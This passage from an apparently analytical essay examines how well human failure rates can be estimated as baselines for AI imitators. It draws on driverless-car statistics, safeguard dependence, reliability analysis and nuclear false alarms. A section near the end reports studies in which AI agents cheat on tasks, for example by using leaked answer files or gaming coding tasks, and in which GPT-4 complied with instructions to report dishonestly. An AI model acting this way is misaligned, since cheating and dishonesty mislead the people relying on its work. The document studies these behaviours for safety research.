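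Some differences remain after this matching. A driverless taxi often travels empty, so there are fewer people in it to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes it examined and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with someone on board, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The matching also can't adjust for the hour, because human mileage data don't distinguish day from night finely enough.

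Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half the share among driverless cars that they did among human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. The first result is less secure than the second because it depends partly on a language model's reading of the crash reports. The same comparison would be a good way to test an imitator. A faithful copy of human drivers should crash in the same ways they do, so a very different mix would be evidence of a poor copy, even if the crash totals matched.

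A good result for one machine is weak evidence about others. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It found fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark for Waymo but significantly more for Cruise, a competitor that has since stopped running driverless cars.

The rate also depends on which humans are counted. Teoh and colleagues point out that their benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. In 2023, about 30% of American road deaths occurred in crashes with a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Removing that share would lower a rate of 1.10 to about 0.8. A developer who copied a random sample of drivers would copy drunk ones too. If the developer copied only sober drivers, the national figure would be the wrong baseline.

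### The person and the safeguards

Around 1966, about 5.5 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven, five times today's rate. Drivers may have improved somewhat since then, but much of the decline came from seat belts, stronger cars, safer roads and better emergency medicine. An AI that faithfully copied a 2025 driver would therefore have a death rate above the 2025 rate if it drove a car built in 1966.

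The same problem arises when the safeguard is another person. At the imaginary plant, suppose the operator enters a dangerous command once in 1,000 times. A colleague checks every command before it reaches the valves and misses one error in ten. The rate at which dangerous commands get through is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

and this is the only rate that appears in the accident record. If the company trains a program on what the operator types and connects it straight to the valves, the program will send a dangerous command about once in 1,000 times, ten times the recorded rate. The imitation has worked perfectly. The company has simply used the pair's accident rate as if it were the operator's.

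Estimating an operator's own disaster rate from the recorded rate, for example by multiplying it by ten, requires knowing how much the safeguard contributes. This is hard to measure even for a well-known safeguard. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients when eight hospitals around the world adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% when hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists, a difference that could have been chance. The record needs no correction if the checklist has no effect, but if it almost halves deaths, a copy of the surgeon working without it would be considerably more dangerous than the recorded death rate implies.

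A developer also can't find the missing errors by studying accidents, because accidents are the errors that got past the safeguards. Gawande and colleagues (2003) studied operations in which surgeons had left something inside a patient. Where staff had counted the sponges and instruments, 88% of the final counts were wrongly judged correct. When a count catches a forgotten sponge, the surgeon takes it out and there is no accident to study, so the 88% is not the share of forgotten sponges that counting misses. A copy of the surgeon that worked without a count would also make the errors that counting now catches, which are absent from the accident files.

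Some safeguards are built into the tools. In February 2017, an Amazon engineer following a standard procedure mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended. Much of the web in the eastern United States went down for about four hours. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot reduce them below a minimum. The same typing error would now be harmless, so engineers should cause fewer outages even though they type no more accurately. An imitator that used the old tool, or reached the servers by some other route, would not have this protection.

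The company could replace only the operator and keep the checker, but her rate of one miss in ten applies to this operator's errors at ten commands an hour. She may miss more if the program makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, sends a thousand commands an hour, or goes so many months without a mistake that she stops looking closely.

### Why two checkers are not a hundred times as good as none

If checkers fail independently and each lets through a tenth of all errors, two together let through a hundredth. A second checker would then cut the recorded rate at the plant from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and a third would cut it to one in a million. But people who do the same job in the same room seldom fail independently. They may be reading the same broken gauge, or be equally tired at four in the morning.

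Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for this, which dates from work on nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Let Q be the probability that a checker misses an error. The model splits Q in two. A fraction β of the misses comes from causes that make every checker fail at once, and the remaining misses are independent. The probability that all n checkers miss the same error is then approximately

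βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

Adding checkers shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first one alone. At the plant, Q is 0.1 and the operator errs once in 1,000 times, which gives these accident rates:

| Checkers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 93,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
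| 4 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

With β at 0.1, no number of checkers can bring the rate below one in 100,000. Shared causes matter even more when the checkers are good. Two checkers who each miss one error in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their misses were independent, but with β at 0.1 they miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

Engineers commonly use values of β between 1% and 10% for duplicated hardware, and β may well be higher for people. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in an Australian children's hospital whose rules required a second nurse to check many of the doses. The second nurse almost always checked, but hardly ever independently, because she usually already knew the first nurse's answer. This kind of double check did not reduce errors compared with a single check.

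The table also assumes that whatever misled the operator doesn't mislead the checkers. Suppose there is one checker, and one in ten of the operator's errors comes from a false gauge reading that he sees too. He approves all of those errors and misses a tenth of the others, so the share that gets through is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. This is nearly twice the share that would get through if he missed only a tenth of all her errors.

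One morning in 2006, the crew of Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway in the dark at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The captain, the first officer and the air traffic controller could each have caught the mistake. But construction had changed the taxi route to the correct runway, the pilots had been chatting about unrelated things while taxiing, and the controller, alone in the tower, had turned away to do paperwork after clearing the plane for take-off. Multiplying the three people's small chances of inattention, as if their lapses were independent, would have greatly underestimated the risk that morning.

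One safeguard can also defeat another. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force from outside. The Germanwings co-pilot waited until the captain left the cockpit and then used the door to lock him out. Having two pilots normally protects against one of them going mad, but the locked door removed that protection.

### A pair or a panel as the demonstrator

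If two people produced the record together, developers could treat the pair as the demonstrator, since the theorems don't require the demonstrator to be one person. At the plant, the demonstrator's policy would then be the probability of each command after the check, and queries would go to both people. A program that copied the pair faithfully would inherit their rate of one in 10,000.

The rate the program learns depends on which commands the company records. If the company saves every command as the operator first typed it, including those the checker rejected, the program learns the operator's rate of one in 1,000. To avoid this, the company must save only the commands that reached the valves, or label the others as rejected.

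The program must also have the information the checker has. Suppose that one start-up in 100 begins with a leaking pipe that no gauge detects. The checker walks past the pipe, notices the leak and stops the operator from opening the feed valve. The pair therefore never causes a release, and at this gauge reading they open the valve 99% of the time. A program that receives only the gauge readings will learn to open it 99% of the time, whether or not the pipe is leaking, and will therefore cause a release in 0.99% of start-ups.

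Cohen and colleagues' fairness premise excludes this case, because opening the valve at the same gauge reading is safe when the pair does it and dangerous when the program does. The problem doesn't show up in the pair's accident record, which is perfect. Someone has to find out what each safeguard responds to and make sure the program receives the same information.

A panel that votes, like a row of checkers, protects less well when its members' errors share a cause. If each of three operators chooses a dangerous command once in 1,000 times, independently, a majority will do so about three times in a million. If a tenth of their errors come from a shared cause, that rises to about 100 times in a million. The panel is then about ten times as safe as one operator, instead of about 300 times.

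Requiring everyone to agree, as in the two-person rule that armed forces use for nuclear weapons, protects better against one malicious member. It works when doing nothing is safe. If pressure is rising in a reactor and somebody must vent it within a minute, each person who has to agree adds another chance of failure. If each operator has a 1% chance of failing to act, venting fails one time in 100 when it requires one operator and about one time in 50 when it requires two. A plant might therefore require two people to open the feed valve but let either of them vent the reactor.

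Developers could also build the panel from imitators of two different people and require both to agree. With one dangerous person in 100,000, the joint rate would be one in ten billion if the two copies were independent, but they might share a training method, a base model and a blind spot. If just 1% of each copy's dangerous behaviour came from such shared causes, the joint rate would be about one in ten million, a thousand times higher. Two copies of the same person given the same input are worse still. Their random choices might differ, but a false reading or clever argument that fools one is likely to fool the other.

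Human workers also tend to make their mistakes at different times, which limits the damage from each, whereas copies of the same software can all fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, after a bug in the program meant to check it let it through. Similarly, a misleading instruction might fool one or two of ten human operators at different chemical plants, but if all ten plants ran the same imitator, it could cause errors at all of them on the same day, even if the average error rate per plant was exactly the human one.

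## Estimating a human rate too small to count

An accident record can show that a catastrophe rate is very low only if people have done the job an enormous number of times. By the rule of three, it takes about 3/p trials without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. The operator at the imaginary plant makes ten decisions an hour, or 20,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours.

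| Rate to rule out, per decision | Decisions without a release | One operator, full time | The whole plant, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 18 months | 4 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 150 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 150,000 years | 34,000 years |

A single release raises the number of decisions required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. An operator who works for 40 years without a release makes 800,000 decisions, so her record can't bring the limit below about 3.8 in a million. The nine operators with clean records have made 788,400 decisions between them, which gives almost the same limit. To get a lower limit, the company would have to pool records from far more people, as the figures for driving and flying do, or use evidence other than releases.

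### Why testing runs out

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did this arithmetic for self-driving cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years at 25 miles an hour, day and night. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock argued that a company can't collect such evidence before it opens its service to the public. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, almost the 275 million, but it drove most of them after its service had opened.

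One way around this is to count something more common. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still protect people in driverless cars. By his reading of the RAND graph, this would require only a million miles, or a year's driving for 100 cars. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would also have to encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often.

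Software engineers had met the problem earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began to work on it because some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that before any testing every failure rate seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is then

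t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. The nine operators' nine clean years would give them an even chance of nine more, and a one-in-eleven chance of ninety more. To be 99% sure of the next ten years, the plant would need a clean record of 990 years.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recognises that statistical testing can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Regulators have still approved systems that need it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, and *Design for Validation* quotes its head of avionics as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

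### Starting from a belief

Nobody thinks every rate is equally plausible for a trained operator. Bayesian methods let testers combine a record with their prior beliefs, but usually require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on made-up details of the prior.

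Conservative Bayesian inference lets testers avoid making up most of the prior. They state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits those beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied this method to self-driving cars and compared the results with RAND's.

Suppose the managers are 90% sure that the nine operators' release rate is below 10⁻⁷ per decision, and want to know how sure they can be that it is below 10⁻⁶. In the worst case allowed by their belief, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ with probability 0.9 and just above 10⁻⁶ with probability 0.1. The chance of 788,400 decisions without a release is 0.924 at the lower rate and 0.455 at the higher one. The managers' confidence after seeing the record should therefore be

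0.9 × 0.924 / (0.9 × 0.924 + 0.1 × 0.455) = 0.948.

The managers have reached 95% confidence with about a quarter of the three million decisions that the rule of three requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. But if the managers start out 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ and ask whether it is below 10⁻⁹, the same record raises their confidence only from 90% to 90.006%. At that level the record adds almost nothing to their initial belief, and it isn't clear what could justify such a belief about a person.

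The calculation also treats decisions as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may succeed or fail together, which would suit human operators better. In the extreme case, each person is either dangerous or not, so further decisions by the same nine people provide little evidence about a newly hired tenth. For that question, n is nine, and the upper limit on the share of dangerous operators is 28%.

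### Building the rate from ordinary mistakes

Human reliability analysis starts from errors common enough to measure. An analyst divides a job into steps, looks up a nominal error probability for each, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure and poor training. Most of the methods come from the nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann published the handbook for the oldest, THERP, in 1983. Williams developed HEART a few years later, and Gertman and colleagues described SPAR-H, a simpler method for American regulators, in 2005.

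Suppose the plant's 400 hours of start-up consisted of 50 start-ups, each lasting one shift, and the nine operators did 45 of them. At one step the operator, who is in a hurry, must check that a line is shut before she opens the feed valve.

| Method | Nominal error probability | Adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.003 | × 5 for a heavy workload | 0.015 |
| SPAR-H | 0.001 | × 10 for barely enough time, × 2 for high stress | 0.02 |
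| HEART | 0.003 | × 5 for lack of time, × 2.6 for an unfamiliar situation | 0.039 |

The HEART multipliers depend on how strongly the analyst judges each condition to apply. Lack of time can multiply the error rate by up to 11, and an analyst who thinks it applies at 40% of full strength uses a multiplier of 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1) = 5.

An alarm then gives the operator a minute to close the valve again, and operators fail to do so 1 time in 100. If the two failures were independent, the THERP estimate for a release would be 0.015 × 0.01 = 0.00015 per start-up. But the hurry that caused the first mistake may well cause the second. Analysts using THERP who judge the dependence to be high replace a failure probability N with (1 + N)/2. This turns 0.01 into 0.505 and makes a release about 50 times as likely. The nine operators made 17,520 decisions for every start-up, so the estimates range from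 9 × 10⁻⁹ per decision (THERP, independent) to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ (HEART, high dependence).

Kirwan and colleagues tested such methods in 1997 by asking 30 analysts to estimate 30 error probabilities for which real data existed. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third technique. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real figure. That accuracy is respectable for setting priorities at a plant, but more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

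The International HRA Empirical Study, which reported between 2009 and 2014, compared analysts' predictions with the performance of fourteen real crews in simulated reactor emergencies at Halden in Norway. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict where the crews would fail, and their probabilities for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. Several methods underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest actions. In one emergency, a second fault hid the usual signs of a leak, and half the crews took too long to isolate the leak. In a later study at an American plant's simulator, several teams used the same method, and their estimates still differed considerably.

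Simulator studies of this size can't check a small probability. Even if none of 14 crews fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 19%. Analysts reach much smaller numbers only by multiplying probabilities, and the profession distrusts the result. A 2005 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests not putting the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence below about one in 100,000, because below that level it is hard to exclude causes that nobody has modelled, such as a heart attack.

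### Counting near misses

Precursor analysis starts from real events that could have become accidents. If the record covers n decisions and near miss i had a chance cᵢ of ending in a release, the estimated rate is

(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …) / n.

Suppose the nine operators had 18 near misses. In 15 of them, several safeguards were still working, and engineers put the chance of a release at one in 1,000 for each. In the other three, only a relief valve stood in the way, and the estimated chance was one in 20 for each. The expected number of releases is 0.015 + 0.15 = 0.165, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per decision. The three valve events account for over 90% of that, so the estimate depends mostly on how reliable the valve is. The rate would be 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ if the valve failed one time in five and 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ if it failed one time in 200.

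American nuclear regulators have used this method for decades. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) found 169 precursors at American reactors between 1969 and 1979, and estimated that severe core damage would happen once every 220 to 590 reactor-years. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident that severe, although even the lower rate would have meant about seven. But reactors became safer after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the gap was error in the estimate.

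The method has been better at showing which accidents are possible. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and shut off emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and survived. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island.

But near misses don't help predict accidents that happen in a different way. Ordinary injuries had become less common at BP's Texas City refinery before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

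### Extrapolating from bad days

If the plant has recorded the highest pressure in every shift, extreme-value theory can use the bad shifts to estimate the chance of a disastrous one. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which readings exceed a high threshold u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so that

P(peak > u + y) = ζ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here ζ is the share of shifts in which the pressure exceeds the threshold, σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ determines how slowly the tail thins out. Suppose the pressure exceeded a threshold of 12 bar in 99 of the nine operators' 9,855 shifts, σ is 0.5 bar, and the vessel bursts at 17 bar. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−y/σ), and the chance of a burst is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per shift, or 6 × 10⁻⁹ per decision.

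But with only 99 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. Raising ξ by one standard error multiplies the estimate by about 20, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per decision, and raising it by two gives 5 × 10⁻⁷. If ξ is −0.1, the pressure can never reach 17 bar. The ten years of measurements are compatible with all of these values of ξ.

Traffic researchers use the method on near-collisions. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) filmed junctions in Indiana for eight hours each and found a promising relationship between their estimates and recorded crashes, though the estimates were very uncertain. The method failed more clearly when Philip and colleagues fitted an extreme-value distribution to temperatures in the Pacific Northwest up to 2020. The heatwave of June 2021 was hotter than the highest temperature the distribution allowed. An operator can also depart from her usual pattern altogether, such as by opening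 the wrong valve at normal pressure, which pressure readings can't help predict.

### Rehearsing the emergency

A simulator can produce in an afternoon an emergency that a plant sees once a year. The researchers then have to scale the failures down to the emergency's real frequency. Suppose a certain leak occurs once in 100,000 decisions, and in 200 simulated leaks the nine operators caused two releases. The estimated contribution of such leaks to the release rate is

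10⁻⁵ × 2/200 = 10⁻⁷ per decision.

Two failures in 200 are compatible with a true failure rate between 0.12% and 3.6%, so the estimated rate ranges from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. Waiting for 200 real leaks would take about 230 years.

The general method, called importance sampling, weights each simulated case by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. Feng and colleagues (2023) used a version of it to test self-driving software against dangerous manoeuvres by other cars, and reported that it was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing. The gain is smaller with people because they get tired and learn to expect trouble. Expecting trouble helped the airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator. If surprise made the plant's operators five times as likely to fail, the estimate of 10⁻⁷ would become 5 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate also omits any emergency that nobody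 thought to simulate, however likely it is.

The imitator doesn't get tired, so developers could test it on three million simulated decisions to show that its own release rate in simulation is below one in a million. This would be good evidence if the simulator were realistic. But the developers would then be relying on the test and would hardly need the theorem or the human's rate.

### Asking experts

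Where no trials exist, someone has to estimate the rate by judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and argues that risk managers often have to get imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts. In the official inquiry into the disaster, Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

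Structured methods try to find out beforehand whose judgement to trust. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", each expert answers questions to which the organisers know the answers, giving a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A well-calibrated expert who answers 20 questions should find about one true value below her range, nine in its lower half, nine in its upper half and one above it. Suppose another expert finds five in each of the four places. If sₖ is the observed share in each place and pₖ the expected share, the test statistic is

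2 × 20 × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ) = 20.4.

A well-calibrated expert would do this badly about one time in 7,000, so the method gives his opinion almost no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on questions they had held back, and weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of 33 studies. Most individual experts in such studies score poorly on calibration, which is a good reason to test them. But the calibration questions concern measurable quantities. An expert may predict well how often pumps fail and still have no idea whether an operator's release rate is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Suppose the plant's weighted panel gives a 90% range from 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

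| Method | Evidence at the plant | Estimated releases per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | No release in 788,400 decisions | Below 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Human reliability analysis | One hazardous step per start-up | 9 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Near misses | 18 events | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Extreme values | 99 shifts with high pressure | 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Simulated leaks | 2 releases in 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
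| Expert panel | 90% range | 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

These three contributions should be added rather than averaged, because the pressure readings cover burst vessels, the simulations cover one kind of leak and the reliability analysis covers one step of a start-up. The total should also include the contributions of any causes that nobody has listed.

The imitator's guarantee depends heavily on where P falls in this range. Over ten years (t = 876,000 decisions), the more useful bound for the cautious imitator is 2Pt plus the small term α/w. If P is 9 × 10⁻⁹, 2Pt is 1.6%, but if P is 10⁻⁶, it exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even the 1.6% is optimistic, because the bound needs a P that holds in every situation, and these methods estimate an average.

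### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose a consultant now multiplies enough small numbers together to conclude that the operators' release rate is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should simply believe such a figure, because it is only the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

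P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

In their example, a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. This gives

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a better calculation that lowered 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would change practically nothing.

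One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of how often such arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of drug administrations had a dosing error, even though the staff had strong reasons to calculate doses correctly.

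One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One influential analysis put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating a strange form of matter at under 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. Five years after the accelerator started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had relied on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would see no matter how dangerous the universe was. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year. Physicists have still gone on quoting tiny numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, co-author of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

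Ord and colleagues argue that when a computed risk is close to zero, a mistake is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance of error, though never to zero. Their own argument might also be mistaken, but even if there is only a 10% chance that it is right, the estimate in their example rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

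The weak point is P(X | ¬A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. At the plant, the operators' record helps with it. If the consultant's analysis is worthless, the managers still know from counting that the rate is probably below 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. With a one in 1,000 chance of error, the estimate is then at most about

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.8 × 10⁻⁹,

which is only five times the consultant's figure. But Kirwan's results suggest a much higher chance of error. If 28% of such analyses are badly wrong, the second term becomes 0.28 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the estimate could be as high as one in a million. Some of those errors would be on the safe side, so this is a pessimistic figure. Still, the consultant's work has improved on plain counting by a factor of about four, not 4,000. For a catastrophe that has no record of trials, there is no such limit on the second term.

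### Deliberate harm and rule-breaking

Human reliability analysis covers mistakes, and the THERP handbook explicitly excludes malicious acts. Records of insiders who harm their employers are a poor substitute. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) notes that most known human insiders turned against their organisation only after joining it, so screening at recruitment could not have found them. Some then hid their actions for decades, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out. The plant might therefore have an undetected saboteur even after ten years with no recorded sabotage.

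For milder dishonesty, researchers can put people and AI systems in the same situation and count how often each cheats. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a game in which a player reports a die roll and earns more for higher numbers. The researchers recruited 975 people to report rolls on somebody else's behalf, following that person's written instructions, and paid them to comply. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, 42% of the people complied when the instructions asked for outright cheating, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

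These measured human baselines show how much a baseline depends on the situation. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 95% of people were honest when they reported rolls for themselves. A developer who had measured only that would have badly misjudged how similar people behave under dishonest instructions. The AI models are now old, and the stakes were a few cents. A study of this size also couldn't measure a rare act, since even if none of the 975 people had cheated, the upper limit on their cheating rate would have been 0.3%.

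Newer work has mostly measured cheating by AI models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents hard assignments and left a way to cheat where the agents could find it, such as a file containing the answer. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any of 240 attempts.

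The rule of three puts the upper limit on the two Claude models' joint rate in those tasks at 1.25%. Yet Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks in *CheatBench*. A clean record in one kind of task evidently did not predict a clean record in another, and there is no reason to assume that people are more consistent. Giving the same tasks to human professionals, with something at stake, would show whether a faithful copy of them would cheat less than these models.

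Borrowing a human baseline from older research is less satisfactory. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested AI agents making audit judgements under pressure from superiors, clients and colleagues. Under most of these pressures, the agents did the opposite of what people did in classic studies. But those people had taken different tests, and more recent human studies have conflicting results, so the paper advises caution about the comparison.

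### What can be established and what must be assumed

The lowest failure rate anyone can establish depends on whose rate it is and under what conditions. For a particular group in a specific simulated emergency, researchers can establish a rate as low as about one in 1,000, which takes 3,000 drills without a failure. For everyday work, a company that has kept honest records for a long time can establish a rate as low as a few in a million per decision for a team, though hardly for one person. Using prior beliefs, near misses and simulations might lower this limit by another factor of ten, if people outside the company check the inputs.

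Much lower figures, such as the 9 × 10⁻¹¹ deaths per decision for American drivers, exist only for huge populations. They are averages, so they don't establish the rate for any one person a company might copy.

A rate of one in a billion for a particular demonstrator is therefore an assumption today, even if a calculation supports it. Any very low rate in conditions she has never met is also an assumption. The exact zero that Kosoy's proof needs is another, because no finite record can show that a probability is zero. *Design for Validation* recommends building a system so that its reliability does not directly depend on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. An imitator whose only protection is its demonstrator's good behaviour does not meet this recommendation. It would depend less on her error rate if it also had a relief valve, a limit on what it can do, or a second, different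 system checking it.

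## Human risk where a whole civilization is at stake

The rate of catastrophes is harder to estimate for humanity than for a chemical company, which can pool records from many similar plants, because humanity has only one history. That history includes two nuclear attacks in 1945 but no war between nuclear powers that killed millions. Researchers have still tried to estimate how often human error or intent will cause a catastrophe, here meaning an event that kills millions of people or more. Most of their central estimates for nuclear weapons lie between one in 2,000 and one in 50 per year, far above the tiny rates that the imitation theorems require.

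### False alarms in North America

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software for testing the computers had somehow put a simulated attack on the live display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard.

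Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. They concluded in less than six minutes that the attack wasn't real, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown found this reassuring on the whole, because people had been able to overrule a computer's mistake.

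Other accounts are less reassuring. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the warning appeared. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, which Brown's memo denies. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming. A minute before he meant to wake the president, he learned in another call that the other warning systems showed nothing. These calls are the best-known detail, but their date is uncertain. The Archive's 2012 account places them in November 1979, while Kimball places them on 3 June 1980.

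On that June night, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced zeros with twos in messages that normally reported "000" missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders confirmed that the sensors had detected nothing.

In both cases the fault was in computers that displayed or passed on warnings. The sensors were unaffected, so it was more than luck that officers could check the warnings against them. But the sensors could be wrong too. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

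### The officer who doubted his computer

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. In the popular version of the story, he prevented a nuclear war.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts it. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the country's leaders had agreed on a preliminary command. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. In an earlier article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig (2022) adds that at least three command centres stood above Petrov's, and that one of them would certainly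 have recognised the alarm as false.

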